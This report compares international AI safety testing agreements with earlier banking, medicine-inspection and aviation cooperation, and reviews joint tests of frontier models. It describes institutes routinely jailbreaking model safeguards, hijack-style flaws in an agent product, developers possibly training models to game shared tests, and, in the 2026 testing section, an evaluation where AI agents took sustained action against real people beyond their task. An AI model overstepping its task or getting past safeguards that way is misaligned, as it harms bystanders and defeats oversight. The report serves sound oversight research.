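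Its effect on safety is less clear. Japanese banks raised about 10 trillion yen between 1987 and 1989 but also expanded their lending, so the new money did little to strengthen them. When the Tokyo market then lost about half its value, the unrealised gains that Japan had fought to include disappeared just when the banks needed them. Banks elsewhere learned to meet the standard without becoming much safer. A loan to a heavily indebted start-up had the same weight as a loan to a company with the best credit rating, and the start-up paid more interest. Banks could also package their safest loans as securities and move them off their books, keeping the weaker ones. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used to avoid the rules in this way equalled more than 25% of total assets at the ten largest American banks. He concludes that the accord may have made banks less secure, though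 his evidence concerns the incentives it created rather than how many banks would have failed without it.

AI developers could respond to a common test in the same way, by training a model to do well on the test without changing its behaviour elsewhere. In other respects the banking analogy is weak. Supervisors could read a bank's accounts and order it to raise money, and they measured capital in dollars and pounds. AI testers have no such unit for how dangerous a model is. The threat of exclusion also worked on banks because a Japanese bank needed a licence to do business in New York, whereas people can download an open-weight model even if its maker has no licence or office in their country.

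### Whose inspectors to trust

In May 1998 the United States and the European Community, now part of the EU, signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors. Each side kept its own product rules. In most sectors, they agreed to accept certificates from each other's approved laboratories, so an American laboratory could certify that a radio met European requirements before the manufacturer shipped it. For medicines, they planned to accept each other's factory inspections. This would spare manufacturers a second round of checks.

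The agreement eventually worked in three of its six sectors: telecommunications equipment, recreational boats and electromagnetic compatibility (whether one device's electrical noise disturbs another). It did not work as planned for electrical safety, medical devices or medicines.

The difference had much to do with who would be blamed for a mistake. Trade officials had promoted the agreement, but safety regulators had to carry it out. For electrical safety, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration insisted on deciding for itself which European laboratories were good enough, as it did for American ones, so the Europeans had little to gain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to judge whether Europe's medicine inspectors were equivalent to its own, and the period ended in 2001 without general recognition. Each European country had its own inspectorate to assess.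 The FDA would also have to answer to Congress if a contaminated drug came from a European factory that no American had visited.

The medicines part revived only after US law and FDA practice changed. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on inspections by capable foreign regulators. From 2014 FDA staff observed European auditors examining national inspectorates, which let them judge how the inspectors worked instead of comparing rulebooks. The two sides revised the agreement in 2017. That November the FDA recognised eight European countries, and it added the rest in stages, reaching all 28 EU members in July 2019.

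Recognition therefore reached the last group of countries 20 months after the first, about five years after the joint work began and 21 years after the original signing. Inspectors on both sides no longer had to repeat each other's visits and could spend more time on factories in other parts of the world. The FDA kept the right to inspect any European factory itself, which made relying on others less risky. Each side also continued to decide for itself which medicines to approve.

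AI institutes could copy the practice of watching each other work. AISI's staff would learn much more about whether to trust CAISI's next evaluation by sitting through several earlier ones than by reading a written procedure. But the 1998 agreement offered manufacturers a way to avoid a second test that the law required. Testing by AISI and CAISI is voluntary, so a developer would save only some staff time if one institute accepted the other's results. Recognition is more likely to have legal value under the EU's AI Act, though the EU would first have to agree to count a foreign institute's test.

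Factories also change slowly, so an inspection of a production line can still be informative two years later. An AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then.

### When trust in the lead regulator failed

In aviation, the authority of the country where an aircraft is designed carries out most of its certification. Other authorities then validate the certificate by examining selected parts of the design and accepting the first authority's findings on the rest. An agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, sets out how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) do this. EASA relies heavily on the FAA for Boeing aircraft, and the FAA relies on EASA for Airbus aircraft. The FAA also delegates much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer.

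The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it soon afterwards. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, and many pilots did not know it existed. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying, and other authorities largely followed its lead.

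They did not wait for it after the second crash:

- **10 March 2019:** An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.
- **11 March:** China grounded the aircraft, and Indonesia followed. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia and Britain stopped flights, and EASA then did so for the whole EU. The FAA said that it had found no basis for a grounding.
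- **13 March:** Canada grounded the aircraft, and the United States did so a few hours later.

The regulator that knew the design best was the last major one to ground the aircraft. It said it was waiting for data linking the two crashes, a defensible standard of evidence, but the others had chosen to ground the aircraft while they waited. They could do so because the agreements left them in control of their own airspace.

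EASA then refused to treat American approval of Boeing's repairs as sufficient. It told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself, conduct its own wider review of the flight controls, and require an adequate understanding of the accidents and better crew training. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX back into service on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. After its review, EASA differed from the FAA in letting pilots disconnect a warning device whose false alarms could distract them, and in barring the aircraft from certain high-precision approaches. Boeing also agreed to develop an additional source of data about the angle of the nose. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

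Relying on each other can still make sense for regulators. Validation spared aviation authorities a great deal of repeated work over the decades in which flying became very safe. But in 2017 EASA relied on the FAA for the part of the design that turned out to be deadly, so it did not catch what the FAA had missed. Europe recovered because EASA still employed people who could examine a flight control system, and because Boeing needed European approval to return its aircraft to European service. An AI institute that came to depend on its partner's tests and let its own testers go could not run its own tests if the partner turned out to be wrong or came under political pressure.

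The analogy between aircraft and AI models fails once a fault appears. Two crashes of the new 737 MAX within five months were hard to miss, and investigators could recover the flight recorders. If an AI model helps someone plan a cyberattack, the victim may never learn which model was used, or that one was used at all. Regulators also knew where every 737 MAX was and could ground them. AISI and CAISI have no such power over AI models, least of all open-weight ones.

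### Comparing the three cases with AI

| | Bank capital | Products and medicines | Aviation safety | AI testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | Supervisors could give banks orders | Regulators set binding rules, but some could not or would not rely on foreign checks | Each authority could certify and ground aircraft | Institutes advise, and developers decide |
| **Control of market access** | Strong: banks needed New York and London | Strong: products had to meet the importing side's rules | Strong: manufacturers needed approval in each market | None through the institutes |
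| **Agreed measurement** | One formula, with some national differences | Each side's own rules, tested by the other's laboratories or inspectors | Largely similar technical standards | Some shared methods, but no common pass mark |
| **Speed** | 18 months from the bilateral proposal to the accord, and until the end of 1992 to apply it | 21 years from signature to full recognition of medicine inspections | Three days to ground the aircraft, and 22 months to complete the European review | Quick to sign, but models may change before a shared test is ready |

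Control of market access explains much of what happened with banks and aircraft. Japan negotiated because its banks needed to keep their access to New York and London, and Boeing answered EASA's questions because it needed to keep its access to Europe. Market access does not explain the medicines case, where both sides had that control from the start and the agreement still stalled. The FDA needed permission from Congress and direct experience of the European inspectors before it would give up its own checks.

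AI institutes have no legal checks to give up, so they can start sharing methods within weeks of signing, and nobody has to decide whether a foreign test is good enough to replace a domestic one. This makes their agreements easier to carry out, but it also means they have less effect. If Britain or the United States later made testing compulsory, its institute would probably become more cautious about accepting the other's results, as the FDA was.

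Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX quickly because each already had the power to do so, and the agreements between them hardly contributed. When regulators had to agree on something new, they took between 18 months and two decades. Revising an agreed standard can also be slow. The Basel Committee proposed a replacement for the 1988 accord in June 1999 and published it in June 2004. If an AI test took five years to revise, most people would have stopped using the models it covered by the time the revision was ready.

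Oatley proposed that each country regulate banks in its own way, within broad principles agreed by all, and that other countries review the results. AI institutes could adapt this fairly easily. They would agree on which dangers to test for and review each other's work, but each could replace its own tests as soon as a new model made them obsolete.

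## What the AI agreements commit governments to do

The AI agreements between Britain and the United States contain nothing as exact as the formula the two countries published when they agreed on bank capital in 1987, which a bank could apply to its own accounts. Governments have published several AI agreements of this kind only as summaries or press releases. The wording still shows how much each government was willing to promise in public.

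*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) proposed three measures for comparing international agreements. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds its parties. Precision is how exactly it defines what they have to do. Delegation is how far the parties let a third party, such as a court, interpret the terms, settle disputes or enforce them. An agreement can score high on one measure and low on another. The Basel Accord, for example, had no legal force, but it was precise enough for anyone with a bank's accounts to check whether the bank met the 8% capital requirement.

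### The British-American memorandum of April 2024

The two governments signed their MoU on 1 April 2024. The next day, the UK government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a note on the memorandum's "key elements". The note's main verb is "intend". Government lawyers usually keep "shall" for treaties and choose softer verbs when they don't want to create a legal obligation, so the memorandum scores low on obligation, presumably as its signatories wanted.

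The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes. They could do this by writing a common test suite, or by adopting the same software and holding a regular call. The note sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the institutes will produce, so it would be hard to show that either had failed to meet this commitment.

The promise of "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model" is the only one that specifies a number, so an outsider can ask whether the test took place. But it has no deadline and does not require anyone to publish the result. Choosing a publicly accessible model also made the promise easy to keep, since no developer had to hand over anything unreleased. Such a test comes too late to affect the decision to release the model, though it can still influence the next version.

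On research, the institutes intend to work together on the science of frontier models and to "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment". This phrase is the most relevant to regulatory divergence, but also the vaguest in the note. It presumably means aligning the two countries' policies on AI's effects on people and institutions more closely. Neither institute makes policy, so they could at most give their governments the same evidence.

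The clause on staff exchanges is even weaker. The institutes intend only to "explore" exchanges, so they could fulfill the clause by considering exchanges and deciding against them.

They also intend to share information across all their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The condition about contracts matters most because it leaves a developer's confidentiality terms in force. A company can therefore prevent a finding about its model from being shared across the Atlantic, even when both governments want to share it.

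Finally, both governments committed to developing similar partnerships with other countries and working on international standards for safety testing. Britain announced a partnership with Canada within seven weeks.

The note contains no promise to share access to models, but the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists "share model access" among the things the two institutes had agreed to do. Either the full memorandum has a term that the note leaves out, or the announcement includes a commitment that the memorandum does not. This matters because access to US models would be worth more to Britain than anything else on the list.

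### From Canada to Australia

The British-Canadian partnership of 20 May 2024 is less formal than an MoU. Canada published the same text as a "joint ministerial statement", and the two governments agreed to work towards a memorandum later. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), AISI would share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facilities for AI researchers, with the Canadian institute for their joint work. This is the most tangible promise in any of these agreements, because computing time costs money and Canadian researchers would soon know whether they had received it. The two countries also promised to put measures in place for staff secondments between the institutes.

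The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, with weaker wording in some places. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes them as "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities", although they had promised nearly two and a half years earlier to make exchanges possible. The announcement does not mention shared computing or the memorandum they had planned. Its wording on standards and sensitive information is more ambitious than before.

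The British and Australian governments describe their agreement, signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026, in different terms. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries "aim to" share information on new capabilities and risks, do joint research and support the International Network. In the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes "will" work together, and the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges. The Australian institute was still being set up at the time, so it could not yet do much for AISI in return.

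Australia had already signed an MoU with Canada, which it published in full on 5 March 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) includes administrative clauses that summaries omit: each side "will" name its responsible officials within 30 days, and together they "will" write a workplan within 180 days. The cooperation itself only "may" include exchanging information on evaluations, developing testing tools and doing joint research on safeguards, and the memorandum leaves the testing to the workplan.

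The memorandum scores as low as possible on the other two measures. One clause rules out any legally binding rights or obligations. Another requires the two departments to settle disputes by talking to each other and bars them from taking disputes to a court, tribunal or other third party. Each department pays its own costs, and neither expects the other to spend more because of the memorandum. Either department can leave with six months' notice.

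### A testing agreement inside a trade dispute

The Technology Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed on 18 September 2025, covers the two institutes in one item of its list of plans for AI. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, they are to work towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and in standards for AI models, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The item does not mention joint tests, and its stated mission is "to promote secure AI innovation". The same list includes promoting exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this as a partnership that the administration has strengthened and refocused.

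The nuclear chapter of the deal is much more specific than the AI provisions. It sets targets of two years for reviewing reactor designs and one year for licensing sites, and it aims for full independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. These targets are no more binding than the AI plans, so the lack of legal force does not explain why the AI provisions are vague. The governments set no target for joint evaluations, although they could have included one.

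The deal provides for political oversight by the parties themselves, so it does not delegate authority to a third party. A working group of ministers is to meet within six months of the deal taking effect, and the governments are to review progress every year.

Under the clause with the largest practical effect, the technology deal becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. In December 2025, three months after the signing, the United States suspended the technology deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Britain first had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. American officials objected to British rules on food and industrial goods and, according to Xinhua's *US suspends implementation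 of tech deal with Britain* (2025), to Britain's digital regulation.

A government that wants to leave the deal must give notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two sides cannot agree on a date. The notice period did not protect Britain, because the United States could suspend its part immediately on the grounds that the trade condition had not been met.

The Financial Times reported that work resumed tentatively in February 2026 with talks on nuclear projects, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the revival as still partial at the end of October. The two sides remained stuck on online safety rules and on Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of what large search engines, social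 networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Washington had threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes.

In this case, differences in regulation damaged the agreement, which did nothing to reduce them. Kirkwood asks whether Britain will now give up some of its power to regulate technology companies in return for closer ties. If it did, the deal would affect regulation after all, but in a way the testing institutes are unlikely to have intended.

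The 2024 memorandum should formally have survived the suspension of the 2025 deal, because the deal states that nothing in it is intended to affect existing agreements between the two governments. Keeping the institutes' basic cooperation in a separate document was therefore useful.

### A regulator and a voluntary tester

The parties to most of these agreements rely on developers' cooperation. The arrangement between the European Union and Singapore differs because the EU's AI Office supervises developers under the AI Act, while Singapore has mainly used voluntary frameworks. Senior officials signed it in November 2024, two weeks after Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation with Britain. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists joint testing of general-purpose models,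 shared tools and benchmarks, work on standards, and exchanges of information about technology and governance.

The list is much like those in Britain's agreements, even though the partners' powers are so different. The ministry's summary includes no provision for the AI Office to accept a Singaporean test as evidence that a developer has met its duties under the AI Act. It also does not explain what happens if a joint test uncovers a possible breach of EU law. A developer might well hesitate to give Singapore's institute a model if the findings could reach the AI Office, which can start proceedings against the developer. The two sides could reduce this problem by testing only public models or by agreeing in advance which results the AI Office may use for enforcement.

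At their summit in November 2026, Britain and the EU committed to launching a digital partnership, planned for early 2027. According to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, the partnership "could cover" AI security and safety.

### The terms side by side

"None published" in the table means that only a summary or an announcement is public, so the full agreement may contain more.

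| Date and parties | Specific duties | Model access | Sensitive information | Standards | Disputes and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2024:** UK and US | At least one joint test, a shared approach to evaluation | Joint test on a public model; AISI's announcement adds "share model access" | Sharing subject to laws and contracts | Work with other governments on testing standards | None published |
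| **May 2024:** UK and Canada | Share computing time, arrange secondments, work towards an MoU | None | None | Regular exchange of information | None |
| **November 2024:** UK and Singapore | Develop testing frameworks together | None published | Frameworks for sharing information and for intellectual property | Work together on international standards | None published |
| **November 2024:** EU and Singapore | Joint tests and benchmarks, with no number or date | None published | None published | Joint activities for general-purpose AI | None published |
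| **September 2025:** US and UK | Exchange staff, ministerial group, yearly review | None | None for the institutes | Best practices in measurement and standards | Depends on trade progress; 180 days' notice if no date agreed |
| **March 2026:** Australia and Canada | Name officials in 30 days, write a workplan in 180 | None | No authority to share classified material; the rest confidential | Coordinate on guidelines and standards | Consultation only; six months' notice |
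| **May 2026:** UK and Australia | Share information, do joint research | None published | None published | Develop best practice for testing | None published |
| **October 2026:** UK and Canada | Regular exchanges; explore coordinated evaluations | None published | Five Eyes channels | Interoperable standards | None published |

The column on model access is nearly empty. Governments arrange access with the companies instead, as Singapore did when it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models* reports that the company announced the memorandum on 14 October 2026, the day after Britain and Canada renewed their partnership. On Britain's access, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the AI minister as saying that a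 country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The agreements of 2024 were mostly about building a new science of testing. By 2026 governments were paying more attention to who could receive the results. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Britain and Norway made a different arrangement on 12 November 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, AISI and its Norwegian counterpart are to share good practice on testing, while the two national cybersecurity agencies are to be the channel for cyber matters. The statement also covers defence, including joint work on military uses of AI.

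These channels are useful because intelligence and cybersecurity agencies already have the cleared staff and protected networks needed to receive findings about weapons. But they also exclude the EU and Singapore, which are outside the Five Eyes. The EU's AI Office, which can order developers to act, may therefore be among the last to learn of a dangerous capability that AISI has discovered.

Britain and Canada also expanded their commitments on standards. In 2024 they promised to exchange information about their work on standards. In 2026 they promised to develop interoperable standards, which would let each country interpret work done under the other's rules, in order "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This goes further than any of the other agreements but still falls well short of mutual recognition. Neither country has a frontier testing requirement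 that the other's test could satisfy. An interoperable standard would become much more valuable if either country made such testing a legal requirement, or if the EU adopted the standard.

Promises to test together have not become firmer. No later agreement in the table repeats the numerical commitment of April 2024, and Britain and Canada are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations. This may be because joint testing has become routine and no longer needs a promise, or because the institutes found it harder than they had hoped, but the wording alone isn't enough to tell.

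### Are informal agreements empty?

Critics can make a strong case from the texts that the agreements require little of governments. Britain and the United States could have met every checkable commitment in the 2024 note by testing one publicly available chatbot once. None of the agreements gives an outsider the power to judge whether a party has kept its commitments, and the two MoUs published in full commit no new money. Such promises are shallow by Downs and colleagues' definition of depth.

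Supporters reply that informal agreements are fast. The British-American partnership took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, five months after both countries had announced their institutes. The technology secretary informed Parliament in a written statement on 16 April 2024, 15 days after the memorandum was signed (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). The government would normally have had to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Civil servants can sign informal agreements themselves, as they did for Australia and Canada, and can amend them without starting again. The governments did not have to renegotiate a treaty when the institutes in London and Washington changed their names and priorities.

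This is a good argument for informality at the start, when nobody knew which tests would matter. It is weaker on results, because a quick signature does not guarantee quick work, as the Canadian secondments show. Informal agreements are also easy to stop, as the United States showed with the Technology Prosperity Deal.

The other defence is that informal terms let institutes share sensitive findings that they could never describe in a public treaty. The evidence for this is mixed. An announcement would not list what AISI tells its partners about biological weapons, so there may be useful cooperation that the public text leaves out. But the Australian-Canadian memorandum does not authorise sharing classified, sensitive or protected information that carries a security classification. The two governments would need some other authority for that, and both have one as members of the Five Eyes.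 The sharing that requires the most trust therefore relies on older security arrangements, which have established rules and obligations.

The same memorandum offers only modest protection for confidential material without a security classification. Each side expects the other to keep it confidential, subject to its own laws. If one side wants to disclose it to a third party, it will "seek to provide reasonable notice". A developer's lawyer might find this inadequate and advise the company to forbid sharing altogether, so a firmer promise of secrecy could lead to more sharing.

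The critics are right that governments have promised little, but making the same promises legally binding would achieve little, because a government bound to "explore" staff exchanges would still not have to arrange any. More precise promises would help more. Some vagueness is sensible, since a memorandum that named a particular cyber test could be out of date within a year, but procedures last longer. Two institutes could promise to tell each other about a serious flaw within a fixed number of days and to publish a yearly count of their joint tests. They could also promise to ask every developer, before testing begins, for permission to share the results with the partner institute. This last promise would directly address the word "contracts" in the 2024 note, and it would need neither a treaty nor a new law.

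## What joint testing found and what developers changed

In April 2024, Britain and the United States promised at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. By the end of that year, their institutes had also tested two unreleased models and published the results together. The institutes called these tests joint, but each ran its own. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) more accurately described them as parallel. In a strictly joint test, the institutes carry out one test together, so they first have to agree on how to run it and what counts as success. Parallel testing can go ahead even if neither institute learns anything from the other.

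AISI says one aim of its work with developers and other governments is "to affect how AI is developed". Test scores don't measure whether it has succeeded, so the evidence has to come from changes that developers would not otherwise have made.

### The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 22 October 2024, and AISI and CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) published their test results four weeks later. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse. They compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December. It added the upgraded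 Sonnet to the comparison models but included no tests of safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model Sonnet as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions by itself. The testers' software gave the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated computer and returned the result, and this repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first tried this on practice tasks and corrected any prompts or settings that were limiting the model's performance.

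For hacking, CAISI used 40 public challenges from competitions in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, so a model was less likely to have seen the answers in its training data. These were the main scores:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
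| Public hacking challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | AISI | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

CAISI found Sonnet slightly behind the best older model at hacking, while AISI found it seven points ahead. But CAISI's difference was only one challenge out of 40. The institutes calculated the standard error by dividing the spread of scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. For Sonnet's 13 successes in 40, that gives about seven points, so neither result was good evidence that Sonnet was better or worse than the models it was compared with.

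CAISI's result for o1 was stronger. The model solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. It had ten attempts at each challenge, and CAISI counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. On a single attempt, o1 succeeded 35% of the time on average. The ten-attempt result is probably more relevant for a hacker who can easily try repeatedly.

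AISI's scores were less stable than the table suggests. In November, no model in its published comparison had scored above 36% on the apprentice-level tasks. A month later the best comparison model scored 46%, even though AISI drew all the comparison models from the November group and again used 47 challenges, 15 of them public. The technical report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), warns that results are sensitive to the agent's design, so the most likely explanation is a change in how AISI ran or scored the test. The ten-point rise is larger than Sonnet's lead over its best rival in November. NIST's web summary gives o1's score as 36%, while the technical report gives 46%.

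Only CAISI published results on biology; AISI withheld its findings from both tests. CAISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research that comes with scores from PhD-level experts. Without extra tools, Sonnet scored well below the experts on everything except interpreting tables. With access to biology software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 did about as well as the best older models and also improved with tools.

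The institutes agreed most clearly on Sonnet's safeguards. CAISI tried publicly known attacks, most of which worked. AISI also used private attacks and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards in the version it tested. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems, and that developers have further defences against misuse. But *Bio risks and broken guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said the results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions". It appeared weeks after the model's release. The institutes had shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, but NIST did not report any changes Anthropic made in response.

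The institutes wrote that nobody should read the results as a sign that either model was safe or suitable for release. They added that users with more time would probably find further ways to improve the models' performance. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. The scores could therefore understate what o1 could do, and they did not measure how well the released product would resist misuse.

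### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025

On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with the institutes that gave evidence of changes. The British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal six days later, so everyone involved had a reason to present the work as a success. The accounts are still specific enough to be useful, especially OpenAI's.

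OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes separate tasks for the two institutes. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. It found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

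CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws later, when it attacked the released version, which people were presumably already using. It thought at first that an attacker could not exploit them, and only further analysis showed otherwise. Testers hurrying to finish before release might have recorded the same flaws as harmless.

From May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping someone make a biological weapon. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests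 and answers. OpenAI does not state how many of the vulnerabilities it fixed or how long each fix took.

This repeated testing made it harder for OpenAI to block one attack while leaving the underlying weakness in place. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a broadly effective attack required advanced techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. AISI had access to private information and tested with OpenAI's account bans switched off, so some of the weaknesses it found would have been much harder for a criminal to find.

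Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the institutes' tests of a similar set of classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gives five examples of the institutes' work, all involving ways the classifiers could fail to recognise harmful material. Anthropic patched the weaknesses in one case. In another it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. It was still using the most recent finding to make improvements when it published the account.

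Anthropic does not say how many flaws were found in total or how long repairs took, and it credits most of the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without naming the institute. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both institutes tested the classifiers, but it is unclear whether they planned the attacks together. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's research and evaluations as "completed in partnership with" AISI. This may be accurate for some of the work with Anthropic, but OpenAI's account shows the two institutes examining different risks, mostly in different ways.

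### Testing in 2026

An institute would learn little about a leading model today from the hacking tests of 2024. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI has therefore added simulations of whole attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed the simulation in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

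Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, involving industrial equipment. The following month AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

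AISI published this evaluation alone, without CAISI. Anthropic was already withholding the model from the public, and AISI did not report any change to the model. AISI instead advised organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. The evaluation's benefit therefore depends on whether thousands of organisations follow this advice.

More realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation that gave AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designs them. By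 1 October it could resume most of its work. The Indian Express reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and was working with the US government and major developers to assess the latest models.

CAISI publishes less about its results. NIST states that CAISI's agreements with developers support voluntary product improvements, but it does not state how many of the more than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 led to one. The number of evaluations would be the same even if developers had ignored the findings. In *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, NIST directs the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI studies the same dangers, so the two could still usefully compare results.

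Both governments tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic does not say how many of the hours each tester contributed or describe any joint work between the governments.

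### How methods spread

An agreement could also give each institute better testing methods. The best documented example is Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. AISI's *Fourth progress report* records that the institute made Inspect freely available in spring 2024. By December CAISI was using it in the o1 test. CAISI had adapted a set of challenges developed at Stanford University to run on Inspect, corrected errors in some of them, and classified the skills they tested according to a British scheme.

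Within nine months of the memorandum, British methods had changed how the American institute worked. But anyone could download Inspect, so CAISI did not need the memorandum to get it. The agreement may still have helped, because CAISI's staff were in regular contact with the people who wrote the software and could ask them about it. CAISI's use of the British classification is a smaller change but perhaps better evidence of cooperation, because it has little value to CAISI beyond making the two institutes' results easier to compare.

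The International Network's first joint exercise took place in October and November 2024. Technical staff from Britain, the United States and Singapore met weekly and tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same three public benchmarks. These covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the purpose was to learn how to run a benchmark together. The members knew that models had probably become too good at the first two benchmarks for the scores to be informative.

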